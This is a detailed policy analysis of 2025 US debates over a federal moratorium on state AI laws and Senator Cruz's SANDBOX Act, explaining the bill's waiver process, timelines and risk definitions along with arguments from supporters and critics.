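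Cruz presented the pause as a bargain between a state and the federal government, in which a state that broke its promise would lose money. Arnold and Bullock thought that companies could probably enforce it too, because the text directly prohibited participating states from enforcing their AI laws. In *Morales v. Trans World Airlines* (1992), the Supreme Court let airlines sue under a similarly worded law. If the same reasoning applied, an AI company could have asked a court to block a state's lawsuit against it, and the state could not have escaped the pause by giving up the money. Arnold and Bullock considered this a second violation of the Byrd rule, since a right for outside companies to sue is not a term of a grant to a state. They wrote that the problem remained in the text on 30 June.

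### The case for a freeze

Supporters argued that AI is a national market and that Congress should set its rules. "So much of this deployment of AI is obviously interstate commerce," Obernolte said, according to S&P Global. A developer normally offers the same model in every state, so a strict law in California can change what people in Texas get to use. Cruz likewise argued in his summary that no single state should have the power to set AI rules for the whole country.

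They also thought that differing state laws would hurt small companies most. Google can pay lawyers to help it comply with fifty sets of rules, but a startup with ten employees may not be able to. The American Innovators Network, which lobbies for startups, called compliance with different state laws "a complete barrier to entry." The U.S. Chamber of Commerce and the National Association of Manufacturers made similar arguments. Cruz added that the United States could lose its lead over China because of these costs.

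Some supporters wanted regulation but thought the states were moving too early. Will Rinehart of the American Enterprise Institute, a conservative think tank, argued that a pause would help Congress get regulation right. Colorado's Democratic governor, Jared Polis, reportedly supported a moratorium but wanted it to be shorter. Colorado had passed one of the country's broadest AI laws in 2024.

These are good reasons for Congress to write a national law, but weaker reasons for a moratorium without one. A patchwork is costly because companies face several different rules at once, and Congress could have replaced the state rules with a single federal one. Supporters were counting on Congress to do this later. Guthrie said at the House markup that Congress was "hopefully going to find a solution."

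### The case against a freeze

Opponents doubted that Congress would pass federal AI rules to replace the state laws. In the floor speech *AI Civil Rights Act*, the Oregon Democrat Merkley (2025) objected that the House had proposed a ten-year ban on state AI laws without any plan for the risks of AI. Alexandria Ocasio-Cortez, a New York Democrat in the House, pointed out that Congress had not enacted any of the AI task force's proposals after two years of work, and she expected a moratorium to make further inaction more likely. Her prediction is the best argument against the moratorium, because companies that dislike state laws have a reason to support a federal replacement, and they would have lost that reason once Congress froze the state laws.

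People worried about AI safety made the same objection. *A Live Look at the Senate AI Hearing*, a post on the forum LessWrong, accepted that Congress might reasonably override state laws while creating a federal system for AI models, but complained that the moratorium offered "literally nothing" in exchange. It also warned that states would be unable to update old laws that fit AI badly. The House text partly addressed this by exempting laws that removed obstacles to AI.

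Encode AI and Americans for Responsible Innovation, two groups that campaign for AI safeguards, also opposed the moratorium. The Senate Commerce Committee's *New Cruz Budget Reconciliation Bill Same as the Old* (2025) lists them among many opponents, along with Anthropic, the developer of the AI model Claude. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, argued in a *New York Times* op-ed that AI was changing too fast for a ten-year freeze, and he proposed a federal transparency requirement for frontier developers instead.

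Republican opposition mattered more to the outcome. Seventeen Republican governors, 40 state attorneys general and the conservative Heritage Foundation opposed the proposal, according to the Senate Commerce Committee's *Senate Strikes AI Moratorium from Budget Reconciliation Bill in Overwhelming 99-1 Vote*. In June, less than three weeks after the House passed the moratorium, the hardline conservative House Freedom Caucus told Republican senators that Congress did not yet "fully understand the implications" of stopping state regulation for ten years.

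Some state legislators cited the Tenth Amendment, which reserves to the states the powers the Constitution does not give the federal government. Congress can generally override state regulation of interstate commerce, so the argument was probably stronger politically than legally. It was also awkward to dismiss for Republicans who had long defended state authority.

Child-safety groups worried about losing protections that existed or were close to passing. Common Sense Media, Moms Against Media Addiction and the consumer group Public Citizen circulated a petition that had more than 60,000 signatures by 23 June. Cruz replied that general laws on child safety and sexual abuse material would remain in force. That was largely true, but it did not help states that wanted rules specifically for AI, such as limits on chatbots that act as companions for children.

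### The deal with Marsha Blackburn

Blackburn, a Tennessee Republican and a frequent critic of large technology companies, was one of the first Republican senators to oppose the provision. Her state had a law protecting musicians from AI imitations of their voices, and Tennessee's attorney general said on 27 June that the revised moratorium was still too broad. The Daily Caller News Foundation (2025) reported that Blackburn proposed a two-year pause and Cruz dismissed it.

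By 30 June Cruz and Senator Marsha Blackburn had agreed on a five-year freeze. A draft on Blackburn's website, *Support for Artificial Intelligence Under the Broadband Equity, Access, and Deployment Program*, listed kinds of general law that states could still enforce, including laws on child online safety, deceptive business practices, and the use of a person's name, image, voice or likeness.

Even a law on the list of exemptions had to address AI "without undue or disproportionate burden." A company sued under a child-safety law could have argued that the law unduly burdened its AI system, and the state would have had to litigate that claim before it could enforce the law. The list also covered only laws of general application, so it would not have protected a New York law written for frontier models. Public Citizen's *Senators Should Not Fall for Deceptive AI Moratorium ‘Revision’* (2025)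 claimed that the new language "fixes nothing," which was an exaggeration, because halving the moratorium's length was a real concession.

Blackburn abandoned the deal that evening. She said the provision could let large technology companies "continue to exploit kids, creators, and conservatives," according to the Ars Technica article *Ted Cruz plan to punish states that regulate AI shot down*. She argued that Congress should first pass its own protections, such as an online safety law for children and a national privacy law. She then joined Cantwell and Susan Collins, a Maine Republican, in sponsoring an amendment to remove the whole provision. Cruz withdrew the compromise, so the Senate never voted on the five-year version.

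### Why 99 senators voted to remove it

The Senate adopted Blackburn's amendment shortly after 4 a.m. on 1 July, during a 27-hour session of votes on the bill. Thom Tillis, a North Carolina Republican, cast the only vote against the amendment.

Cruz had probably lost before the vote began. If all 47 members of the Democratic caucus voted to remove the provision, they needed only four Republicans. Blackburn and Collins were sponsoring the amendment, and Josh Hawley of Missouri had been planning one with Democrats since early June, according to Axios' *Budget bill tech provisions fracture Senate* (2025). One more Republican would have been enough. Nobody tested the true count, but supporters had good reason to expect defeat once Blackburn left the deal.

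After that, voting to keep the moratorium would have gained its supporters almost nothing, because the provision was about to be removed, and would have put them on record against Republican governors and child-safety groups. Cruz acknowledged that many of his colleagues "would prefer not to vote on this matter" and voted for the amendment himself.

Republicans also had to protect the larger tax bill. The provision was a major obstacle for some conservatives otherwise willing to support the bill, according to the Daily Caller News Foundation, and removing it made it easier for them to vote yes. Republicans had no votes to spare when the Senate passed the bill 51–50 later that day, with Vice President JD Vance breaking the tie, according to Inside Privacy's *Senate Nixes State AI Enforcement Moratorium*. Tillis had less reason to support removing the provision, since he was retiring and already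 opposed the whole bill.

The margin therefore greatly overstates the opposition to preemption. Cruz and his allies still supported it, and even the amendment's sponsors did not oppose federal rules in principle. Cantwell said the vote would allow Congress to work on a national framework, and Blackburn objected that federal protections had to come before any limit on the states. A vote on the five-year compromise, with Blackburn still supporting it, might have been close.

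But the result shows how little Republican senators were willing to risk for the moratorium. They did not stay united behind it, even though Cruz said Trump supported the five-year deal and Lutnick had called the bill's AI provision "non-negotiable" for national security. As chair, Cruz could write the provision, revise it repeatedly and get it through the parliamentarian's review, but a few members of his own party could stop him on the floor.

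Cruz blamed the defeat on "outside interests" opposed to the deal, and named China, California's governor Gavin Newsom and a teachers' union leader among those who hated the moratorium. Newser's *Big Bill's AI Regulatory Ban Was Shot Down 99-1* noted that he did not mention the Republican governors and attorneys general who had fought it. The House accepted the Senate's version of the bill, which had no limit on state AI laws, by 218 votes to 214 on 3 July, and Trump signed it the next day.

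## The light-touch framework and the text of the SANDBOX Act, September 2025

On 10 September 2025, ten weeks after the Senate removed the moratorium from the tax bill, Cruz published a broader legislative framework for AI with five "pillars" and introduced the SANDBOX Act, which would carry out part of the first. According to *The Cruz AI Policy Framework & SANDBOX Act*, a commentary from the R Street Institute, a free-market think tank, the framework called for a "light-touch regulatory approach" but was not itself a bill. Erwin's *Senator Cruz Leads on AI* supported the plan but acknowledged that its other parts were still broad principles.

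Cruz presented the framework and the bill at a Commerce subcommittee hearing with Michael Kratsios, director of the White House Office of Science and Technology Policy (OSTP). OSTP would run the sandbox, and Kratsios told Cruz he would support the approach, according to Hendrix and Lennett's *US Senator Ted Cruz Proposes SANDBOX Act to Waive Federal Regulations* (2025). Jay Obernolte was working on a House version, according to Akin's *Chair Cruz Introduces "Sandbox" Bill/AI Framework* (2025).

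### The five pillars and the AI Action Plan

The White House had published its AI Action Plan on 23 July. In his opening statement, released by the Senate Commerce Committee, Cruz praised the plan but argued that the administration needed Congress to pass legislation to carry it out. Roll Call's *Ted Cruz looks to advance Trump AI strategy with new framework* (2025) listed the contents of each pillar of Cruz's framework. The table compares them with the closest proposals in the Action Plan, as reproduced in *2025 AI Action Plan* (2025) by AGORA, an archive of AI laws and policies.

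| Cruz's pillar | What he proposed | Closest part of the Action Plan |
|---|---|---|
| Unleash American innovation and long-term growth | A regulatory sandbox, faster permits for AI infrastructure, federal data for training AI models | Sandboxes, faster environmental permits for data centers, easier access to federal data |
| Protect free speech in the age of AI | An end to government censorship, new AI goals for NIST, resistance to foreign censorship of Americans | Removing misinformation, diversity and climate change from NIST's guide to managing AI risks |
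| Prevent a patchwork of burdensome AI regulation | Federal standards to prevent burdensome state rules, opposition to excessive foreign regulation | Limiting AI-related federal funds for states with restrictive AI laws |
| Stop nefarious uses of AI against Americans | Action against impersonation scams, more protection for children against sexual deepfakes | Helping courts deal with fake evidence |
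| Defend human value and dignity | More attention to bioethics, opposition to AI-driven eugenics | No section on bioethics |

The third pillar went further than the Action Plan, which would have used federal funding to discourage restrictive state laws but accepted that states could pass "prudent" ones. Cruz wanted federal standards that would probably override state laws, but he did not explain what those standards would require, according to Roll Call. Kratsios criticized the patchwork of state laws and described preemption as "something to look at closely." Blackburn, who had helped defeat the moratorium, replied that states had acted because Congress had failed to protect creative work from AI companies.

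The fourth pillar was vague in places. Cruz wanted to extend the principles of his Take It Down Act, which Trump had signed in May, to protect schoolchildren. But Kraus (2026) pointed out in *Ted Cruz Has a Detailed Plan to Loosen AI Regulations* that the act already protected them against sexually explicit deepfakes.

Cruz also left out most of what the White House's *America's AI Action Plan* proposed for dangerous AI systems. The plan acknowledged that experts often cannot explain why a frontier model produced a particular output, and it recommended a research program on understanding and controlling such models. It also has sections on biosecurity and on evaluating frontier models for national security risks. None of Cruz's five pillars mentions these subjects. He told the hearing that his list was "not exhaustive," so the omission does not prove he opposed such work, but it fits the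 low priority he gave catastrophic risk in 2024.

### Two different ideas of a sandbox

Cruz had announced his sandbox bill in May, more than two months before the Action Plan came out. The plan recommended sandboxes where researchers, startups and established companies could quickly test AI tools. Federal regulators such as the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) and the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) would enable them, with help from NIST. Participants would have to share their data and results openly.

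The SANDBOX Act would put the White House Office of Science and Technology Policy (OSTP) in charge and let it overrule the regulators. It would give NIST no role. Companies would have to report to OSTP but would not have to publish trade secrets or confidential business information. This was a reasonable concession to firms that might otherwise stay away, but it would make it harder for outside researchers and other companies to learn from the tests.

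Cruz's proposal had precedents in several states. Arizona and Wyoming created the first American sandboxes, and Utah opened one to all industries in 2021, according to the Senate Commerce Committee's *Sen. Cruz Unveils AI Policy Framework to Strengthen American AI Leadership*. The Reason Foundation's *Sen. Ted Cruz proposes federal regulatory sandbox to encourage AI innovation, development* describes how Utah used a sandbox agreement to let a company develop a mental health chatbot for teenagers. The foundation supports sandboxes but concedes that public reports rarely examine how the products and companies fare in the long run.

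### Who could apply, and which rules OSTP could waive

The U.S. Senate's *SANDBOX Act* (2025), S. 2750, would give OSTP one year to set up a program through which companies could test AI products, or temporarily offer them to consumers, without following certain federal rules. The products would be available "on a limited basis," but the bill sets no maximum number of customers.

An applicant would need a business incorporated or mainly based in the United States, or a plan to establish one within 180 days of signing its agreement with the government, so a foreign AI company could probably qualify by opening an American subsidiary. Applicants would have to disclose criminal convictions, including those of their directors and senior managers, but a conviction would not automatically disqualify them.

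The program would be open to companies that use AI as well as those that develop it. A product, business model or production method would qualify if it used AI "in whole or in part." A bank that used AI to assess loan applications could apply, for example, even if it had bought the software from another company.

OSTP could waive what S. 2750 calls "covered provisions." The bill takes the term's basic definition from the Congressional Review Act, a 1996 law that gives Congress a faster way to overturn agency rules. According to the Congressional Research Service's *The Congressional Review Act* (2024), that law defines a rule broadly enough to include many guidance documents that agencies issue without asking for public comment. The bill expressly adds related guidance, bulletins, answers to frequently asked questions, and rules that a statute requires an agency to adopt.

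The U.S. Code's *Government Organization and Employees* excludes three kinds of rules from the borrowed definition: rules aimed at particular parties, such as one approving a merger; rules about an agency's own management or personnel; and internal procedures that do not substantially affect outsiders. Executive orders would probably be outside the program too, because S. 2750 uses the Congressional Review Act's definition of an agency, which does not include the president.

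OSTP could not waive a statute or a state law. This matters most when a regulation fills in the details of a duty that Congress has imposed. For instance, according to Kraus, the U.S. Chamber of Commerce had asked the administration to relax the requirement that lenders explain loan rejections, because some AI models are hard to interpret. OSTP could waive the regulation on how lenders give those explanations, but the Equal Credit Opportunity Act itself entitles rejected applicants to specific reasons, so lenders would still have to provide them.

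Many important rules would still be open to a waiver. The law firm Steptoe's *A Proposed Framework for Enforcement Discretion Could Significantly Advance Deployment of AI* mentions consumer protection rules, health privacy rules, and possibly export controls on AI hardware and software. Transportation companies might seek relief from rules that assume a human driver. Some likely targets for waivers had already disappeared before Cruz introduced the bill. Kraus reported that the Labor Department and the Equal Employment Opportunity Commission removed AI guidance from their websites early in Trump's second term.

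Cruz told the hearing that the sandbox was "NOT a free pass" and that people using AI would have to follow the same laws as everyone else. He was right about statutes and state laws, but the purpose of the program is to exempt a company with a waiver from a federal rule that its competitors would still have to follow.

### How agencies would weigh the risks

The application would have to explain why the company needed the waiver and how the benefits of its product outweighed the risks. The agency responsible for the rule would then make its own assessment, after seeking advice from the private sector and technical experts. The benefits it would consider include lower costs or greater efficiency for the applicant itself, as well as gains for consumers, new jobs and progress in AI. The agency would weigh these benefits against three kinds of risk, which the bill defines as follows:

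- **Health and safety risk:** a risk "likely to cause" bodily harm, death or a substantial adverse effect on someone's health. The definition includes harm before birth.
- **Risk of economic damage:** likely "tangible, physical harm" to a consumer's property or assets.
- **Risk of unfair or deceptive trade practices:** conduct that is unlawful under the Federal Trade Commission Act or meets the commission's policy statements on deception (1983) and unfairness (1980).

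The definition of economic damage is narrow because it requires physical harm to property. A house fire caused by an AI-controlled heater would clearly qualify, but savings lost to an AI financial adviser's bad investments would be hard to describe as physical harm. The agency might be able to treat the bad advice as an unfair trade practice, but such advice is not always unfair or deceptive in the legal sense.

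The word "likely" also narrows the health and safety category. A product that would probably injure some of its users clearly fits the definition, but one with a small chance of killing a very large number of people may not, even if the expected number of deaths is much higher.

### From application to waiver

OSTP would have 14 days after receiving a completed application to send it to every agency whose rules the company wanted waived. Each agency would decide about its own rules, so one could approve its part of the application while another refused. An agency would have 90 days to send OSTP a record of its decision and could request one 30-day extension.

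The agency would have to explain a refusal in more detail than an approval. It would have to describe how the waiver could cause harm, how likely the harm was, and why it could not approve part of the application or change it to reduce the risk. It could also recommend safeguards that would make the waiver acceptable. The company would then have 60 days to revise its application, and the agency would have up to 60 days to review the new version.

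If the agency missed its deadline, OSTP would have to presume that the agency did not object, and OSTP could then "proceed with the application." Public Citizen described this as automatically granting the waiver, and Biometric Update's *US lawmaker advances new AI regulation bill amid battles over oversight* repeated the description. That simplifies the process, because OSTP could still reject the application, though an administration that wanted to speed up AI development would have little reason to.

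A company could appeal an agency's refusal to OSTP, which would have 60 days to decide whether the company had "sufficiently" answered the agency's concerns. If so, OSTP could approve the waiver over the agency's objection. It would have to explain how the company had addressed the concerns, but the agency could not appeal that judgment within the program. This could let a White House office overrule experts at the FDA or commissioners at the SEC, which Congress designed to have some independence from the president.

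A waiver would take effect only after the company signed an agreement with OSTP and the head of the agency. The agreement would list the waived rules and the steps the company had to take to reduce the risks. OSTP would have to provide a copy within 45 days of granting the application.

The agreement only has to address risks that the agency identified in its record of decision, and an agency that stayed silent would not have produced one. OSTP could still insist on safeguards, but the bill would not clearly require any. The bill also doesn't specify what would happen if the agency head refused to sign the agreement. This might give a reluctant agency a last chance to block a waiver, although the president could pressure most agency heads to cooperate.

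### An example: AI software that reads heart scans

Suppose a company sells AI software that estimates patients' risk of heart disease from images of the heart. The company wants to retrain the software every month on new scans, but an FDA rule requires approval for even minor changes, so the company asks OSTP to waive the rule. The Reason Foundation uses a similar device to argue for sandboxes, because such software could improve with data from more patients.

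Day 0 is the day OSTP receives the completed application. The table assumes that OSTP and the FDA use all the time they have, that the company appeals any refusal the same day, and that OSTP grants the waiver as soon as it can.

| What the FDA does | OSTP could grant the waiver | OSTP must provide the agreement |
|---|---|---|
| Approves or stays silent until its deadline | Day 104 | Day 149 |
| Gets an extension, then stays silent | Day 134 | Day 179 |
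| Refuses on day 104, and OSTP reverses the refusal | Day 164 | Day 209 |
| Gets an extension and refuses on day 134, and OSTP reverses the refusal | Day 194 | Day 239 |
| Asks for safeguards on day 104, and approves a revised application | Day 224 | Day 269 |

Appealing to OSTP could therefore be 60 days faster than accepting the FDA's request for changes, if everyone used all the time allowed. A company confident of OSTP's support would have less reason to negotiate with the FDA.

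Suppose the company gets its waiver and an update makes the software miss signs of disease in some patients. One of them has a heart attack that earlier treatment would have prevented. The company would have to notify OSTP and the FDA within 72 hours. Steptoe points out that this deadline would start with the incident, so the company could miss it before anyone discovered that the software was to blame.

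The FDA could not penalize the company for skipping the waived approval as long as the company followed its agreement. OSTP could revoke the waiver only if the company broke the agreement and failed to correct the problem within 30 days, or longer if OSTP allowed it. An agreement that required a minimum level of accuracy might give OSTP grounds to act. The FDA would keep its powers under statutes and under any rules the waiver did not cover, so the waiver would not help the company if a statute independently required approval for the monthly updates.

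### Waivers for a whole industry

OSTP's director could also apply for a waiver himself, for any rule he thought should be waived to advance AI in the United States. The relevant agency would review the request as if a company had made it. If the agency approved, OSTP would publish the waiver in the Federal Register, the government's official journal. Anyone could then apply to use it by signing an agreement and meeting OSTP's other requirements.

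In the heart-scan example, OSTP could seek a waiver of the approval rule for all makers of similar software. If the FDA refused, OSTP's director would prepare a statement answering its objections and then decide whether his own answers were good enough. Kraus noted that OSTP would in effect be judging its own appeal. The waiver would therefore not really require the FDA's approval.

These applications could make the program much larger than a series of experiments by individual firms. Each company would still need its own agreement, but OSTP could standardize the process so that most of an industry could join. This would address the unfairness of exempting one company while its competitors still had to follow the rule. It would also weaken the program as an experiment, since few companies might remain under the original rule for comparison.

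### Two years that could become ten

A waiver would last two years, and the company could renew it up to four times, for a maximum of ten years. OSTP would have to grant each renewal unless circumstances had materially changed or the company had broken its agreement and could not correct the problem. The agency that wrote the rule would have no vote on renewals. The program would end 12 years after OSTP established it.

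During a waiver, the company would have to tell the public that it was participating, usually on a website. If the product was still being tested, the notice would have to warn consumers that the product might not work as intended and describe the risks the agency had identified. The company would also have to describe the product as a "temporary demonstration," even though it could stay on the market under a waiver for a decade. Consumers could send complaints to the National Artificial Intelligence Initiative Office, a federal coordinating office.

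The company would report to OSTP 40 days after the waiver began, 30 days after its halfway point, and 30 days before it expired. The reports would cover the number of consumers, any harm and what the company had done about it, unexpected risks, and evidence of benefits. The last report would be due on the same day as the company's notice that it wanted a renewal, so OSTP could consider the two together. OSTP would report to Congress each year on the waivers it had granted and their benefits and harms.

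Most of this information would come from the companies. OSTP could inspect their records, but the bill doesn't require an independent evaluation or a comparison with similar products that follow the waived rule. A company's reports might reveal obvious accidents but miss a small increase in errors. With the heart-scan software, for example, doctors might need to check thousands of patients to tell that monthly updates were making diagnoses worse.

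### What consumers and prosecutors could still do

Consumers would keep any existing right to sue for actual damages or to ask a court for an equitable remedy, such as an order to stop a harmful practice. The patient in the heart-scan example could therefore still seek compensation. But this protection applies only to consumers, and it does not expressly preserve claims for other payments, such as the fixed sums that some laws award without proof of loss. Steptoe also thought it unclear whether people could still sue on behalf of the federal government or the public.

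The company would have no immunity from any crime that its waiver did not expressly name. States could probably still enforce their own laws. A company with a federal waiver to use a chatbot for mental health care, for instance, would still have to comply with Nevada's restrictions on such uses.

The protection might also end when the waiver does. The bill bars agencies from penalizing a company "during the period" of its waiver but does not make clear whether they could penalize it afterward for something it did while the waiver was in force. Steptoe thought the drafters probably meant the protection to be permanent. It also noted that employees and suppliers might not be covered unless the waiver named them. A careful company would try to settle both questions in its agreement.

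The bill lists four decisions or failures that people could challenge in court as final agency actions:

- an agency's recorded decision on an application
- OSTP's decision to renew a waiver
- OSTP's failure to provide a written agreement
- OSTP's decision to revoke a waiver

The list does not include OSTP's decisions to reverse an agency, to proceed after an agency's silence, or to refuse to renew a waiver. An opponent could clearly challenge a waiver that the FDA had approved, but if OSTP had approved it over the FDA's objection, the opponent might first have to argue that a court could hear the case. The bill does not forbid lawsuits over unlisted decisions, so a court might still accept them under general administrative law. The omission is still odd, because decisions that override the expert agency are the most likely to need outside review.

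### The fast track for repealing rules

The sandbox was also meant to identify rules that Congress could repeal permanently. Each year, soon after 1 May, OSTP would send Congress a "special message" recommending changes to rules that companies had shown they could safely do without. Under one clause, OSTP would also list any rule that its director thinks Congress should repeal "for any reason." Under another, it would explain why Congress should repeal or amend every rule that OSTP has waived, and even every rule for which an agency has refused a waiver. The drafters may have intended the second clause to cover only OSTP's recommendations.

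Members of Congress could then introduce a joint resolution to repeal or amend some or all of the recommended rules. Both chambers would have to pass it within 60 legislative days of receiving the message, and it would need the president's signature or a veto override. The Congressional Review Act lets Congress reject a rule only as a whole and within a limited time after an agency submits it. Under S. 2750, Congress could use the faster procedure to rewrite a single sentence of a decades-old regulation.

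The procedure would also stop committee chairs from blocking a repeal by ignoring it. A Senate committee would automatically lose control of the resolution after 10 legislative days, whereas the Congressional Review Act requires 30 senators to sign a petition to remove a resolution from committee. If OSTP recommended repealing an SEC rule, for example, the chair of the Banking Committee could delay the resolution for only a couple of weeks of Senate business. As a chair himself, Cruz could keep other senators' AI bills from getting a markup, but his proposal would deny other chairs that power over deregulation.

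The bill sets no time limit for Senate debate on the resolution itself, so opponents could filibuster it, and supporters might need 60 votes to end debate. Kraus described the procedure as needing only majority votes, with no filibusters. That is true of the House, where debate would end after two hours, and of the Senate's motion to take up the resolution, which senators could not debate. The Congressional Review Act limits Senate debate on its resolutions to 10 hours, according to the Congressional Research Service. The lack of a similar limit in the bill may have been a drafting mistake, since the rest of the procedure seems designed to force a vote.

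### What the bill could have meant for frontier models

The bill does not mention frontier models, and its wording suggests that none of its three risk categories covers catastrophic or national-security harm as such. A deadly attack would involve loss of life, but an agency would have to show that the waiver was likely to cause it. Espionage or the loss of a military advantage might not fit any category.

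Suppose a company sought a waiver from export controls to sell advanced AI chips to a foreign buyer, and the Commerce Department feared that the buyer would pass them to a hostile military. The bill lets agencies record other foreseeable risks, so the department could mention this danger in its decision. But the test for weighing benefits against risks lists only health and safety, economic damage to consumers, and unfair or deceptive practices. The company could argue on appeal that the department had refused the waiver for a reason outside that test.

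The bill's text also suggests that future federal safety rules for frontier models could have been waived. The definition of a covered provision has no cutoff date, and it includes rules that a statute requires an agency to write. If Congress passed a law ordering the Commerce Department to write rules for testing whether new models could help someone build a biological weapon, a developer could ask OSTP to waive those rules for its next model. OSTP could approve the request even if the department refused.

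Congress could prevent this by exempting the safety rules from the sandbox or by writing the testing requirements into the statute, which OSTP could not waive. However, legislators usually leave technical details to agencies because those details are hard to write into law and need frequent updates. Tests for frontier models would need updating especially often, so Congress would have had a strong reason to leave them to agency rules that the SANDBOX Act would have let OSTP waive.

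## The dispute over the SANDBOX Act and why it did not advance

Meta, Dell, the chip designer Arm and several free-market groups praised the SANDBOX Act in the Senate Commerce Committee's *Industry Leaders, Policy Experts Back Chairman Cruz’s AI Policy Framework*. They argued that old federal rules keep useful AI products off the market, and that waivers would show Congress which rules it could repeal. Some companies were more guarded, including Microsoft, which thanked Cruz for his leadership and said it looked forward to working with the committee on the bill, but did not endorse it.

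### The rules supporters wanted to waive

The R Street Institute argued that agencies rarely revisit rules after writing them. It cited a 2017 Deloitte survey, which found that agencies had never updated 68 percent of federal regulations and had updated another 17 percent only once. These figures suggest that agencies seldom review their rules, but they do not measure how many rules hold AI back, because an old rule can still be a good one.

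None of the endorsements the committee published mentions a specific federal rule. Business groups were more specific when OSTP asked the public which regulations hinder AI. Besides the Chamber of Commerce's complaint about explaining loan rejections, Kraus writes that Business Roundtable wanted the Federal Reserve to exempt generative AI from 2011 guidance on how banks manage the risks of quantitative models, and that the Foundation for American Innovation, a think tank, objected to transportation rules that assume a human operator.

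The transportation rules are the best example, because a rule that assumes a human driver can keep a driverless vehicle off the road however safe it is. The bank guidance is a weaker example, because a bank needs to know how a model could fail whether or not it is generative AI, and the Federal Reserve could revise its own guidance without a new law. Kraus also pointed out that self-driving cars arguably need new standards. The bill would let Congress amend or repeal a rule permanently, but he noted that it does not encourage amendment over repeal.

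At the September 2025 hearing, OSTP director Michael Kratsios told Cruz that a pilot program for drones from Trump's first term had produced the data the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) needed to write a rule on flying drones beyond the operator's sight, according to the official record, the Senate Commerce Committee's *AI've Got a Plan* (2026). This is good evidence that a sandbox can lead to better rules. But Trump had set up that program by executive order, and the FAA both learned from the flights and wrote the rule.

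The James Madison Institute, a Florida think tank, likened the bill's process to clinical trials. But a clinical trial normally compares patients who receive a treatment with similar patients who do not, and the bill requires no such comparison.

Sandboxes might also be useful in an emergency. *AI sandbox*, from the Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank, noted that Britain's financial regulator used its program during the COVID-19 pandemic to encourage tools for detecting related fraud. However, the SANDBOX Act has no emergency procedure, and an agency could take 90 days to review any application. Cato also conceded that regulation had not hindered consumer AI products much. It expected the main benefits to be in health care, transportation and finance.

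### Would the public be test subjects?

J.B. Branch of the consumer group Public Citizen said the bill "treats Americans as test subjects" and would give companies with unsafe products "hall passes" from the rules, according to Roll Call. The Coalition for Sensible Safeguards (2025), an alliance of more than 220 groups, argued against the bill more fully in a December letter to congressional leaders. Signers included labor unions, consumer groups, environmental organizations and the Center for Democracy & Technology.

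The letter was about consumers, workers and the environment. No group that works mainly on catastrophic AI risk signed it, and it did not raise the possibility that OSTP could waive future safety rules for frontier models.

The signatories overstated some of their objections. OSTP could waive only agency rules and guidance, but they wrote that the bill could arguably apply to "any law or regulation." Besides a public notice, the bill requires incident reports and an agreement on reducing risks, and it preserves consumers' right to sue for damages. The signatories wrote that the notice would be the only protection for consumers.

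The signatories were right that the notice is weak. The U.S. Senate text would let a company post it on a website and would not require the company to get anyone's consent. This might be enough for people who choose to use an experimental chatbot, but a loan applicant may not know that AI is assessing the application and would have no reason to look for a notice.

They also objected that agencies would not have to consult the people at risk. The bill directs agencies to seek advice from "the private sector" and technical experts but does not mention affected communities. The public could comment on OSTP's criteria for assessing risks before OSTP adopted them, but would have no right to comment on a particular waiver. A patient group could therefore argue for strict standards but not learn of a company's application until OSTP had granted it.

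The letter's claim that applicants would drive the risk assessments is partly right. The agency would make its own assessment, but if it missed its deadline, the company's account of the risks might be the only one OSTP had. Missed deadlines seem likely for the most advanced systems. Kratsios told the hearing that the ability to evaluate AI models was "still not complete" and that improving it was his top priority for NIST.

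The SANDBOX Act overrides no state law, but the AI Now Institute's *Reject Federal Sandbox and Civil Immunity Bills* wrongly included it among bills that would block states from passing and enforcing AI laws. The act would have OSTP share information with similar state programs and accept joint applications from companies that need both federal and state relief.

### White House power and favored companies

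Democrats at the hearing were more concerned with who would make the decisions. Cantwell asked Kratsios whether an "AI Czar" would be "waving a wand every day saying no and yes." He replied, "No, no, that sits with the agencies." His answer fits the sandboxes in the AI Action Plan, which regulators would run, but Cruz's bill would let Kratsios's own office approve a waiver that an agency had refused.

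Lisa Blunt Rochester, a Democrat from Delaware, said she was not sure OSTP was the right place for a federal sandbox, "if we need one at all." She did not oppose sandboxes in general, and at the hearing she presented the AI sandbox Delaware had launched that summer as an achievement.

Some supporters saw OSTP's power over the agencies as an advantage. The Abundance Institute praised the bill because it "flips the burden onto regulators." A reasonable argument for this view is that officials may be too cautious, because the public usually blames a regulator when a product it approved hurts someone but seldom notices when a regulator delays a product that would have helped. An outside office could correct for that, but OSTP would be a poor choice if its main goal were to speed up AI development.

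The bill would also let OSTP help a company complete its application, including by suggesting which rules to cover. If the agency then refused, OSTP would decide the appeal on an application it had helped write.

The Cato Institute supported the idea of a federal sandbox but warned that presidents could use this one to give favored firms a decade of special treatment. The bill would partly limit that risk by requiring OSTP to grant any application that every agency involved had approved, even if the president disliked the company. OSTP's annual report to Congress would also name every company with a waiver and include the program's documents, which would make favoritism easier to detect.

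These safeguards have the least effect in contested cases. If the FDA rejected similar applications from two companies, OSTP could reverse one refusal and uphold the other, and Congress might not learn of it for months. Cato suggested limiting the scope and length of waivers and adding a way to veto both approvals and denials. It also noted that the bill provided no money, although OSTP and the agencies would need staff to review applications and monitor the results.

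### A redesign from a supporter of sandboxes

The most detailed alternative came from Ryan Nabil of the National Taxpayers Union Foundation, a group that generally favors less regulation. In *Why the United States Needs Better-Designed AI Sandboxes*, Nabil (2025) argued that a sandbox should mainly help regulators learn how to write better rules, while the SANDBOX Act's stated purposes are new AI products, economic opportunities, jobs and innovation. The table lists the five changes he proposed.

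| Nabil's criticism of the bill | His proposed change |
|---|---|
| Its purpose is jobs and growth | Make regulatory learning the purpose |
| A White House office without regulatory expertise would run it | Create separate sandboxes under the regulators of each sector |
| Waivers would be too broad and too long | Limit tests to one or two years, and waive only rules that seriously obstruct them |
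| It lacks clear criteria for choosing companies | Publish the criteria, and favor projects that would teach regulators the most |
| Lessons would lead to reform too slowly, through Congress | Review results regularly and use them in agencies' own rulemaking |

Nabil slightly overstated how long waivers could last. He wrote that they could last twelve years, which is the lifetime of the whole program, but a single company's waiver could last ten. Ten years is still much longer than the six months to two years that most financial sandboxes allow.

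Moving the program to the regulators would make the biggest difference. It would end OSTP's power to overrule them, and the people who write the rules would see the evidence first. Under Cruz's bill, companies would send their regular reports to OSTP, and the agency whose rule was waived would be entitled only to notices of harmful incidents. But if regulators ran the program, an overly cautious agency could refuse every application, and a company whose product fell under several agencies might need several approvals. To address this last problem, Nabil proposed a joint sandbox in sectors such as finance, where many regulators share authority.

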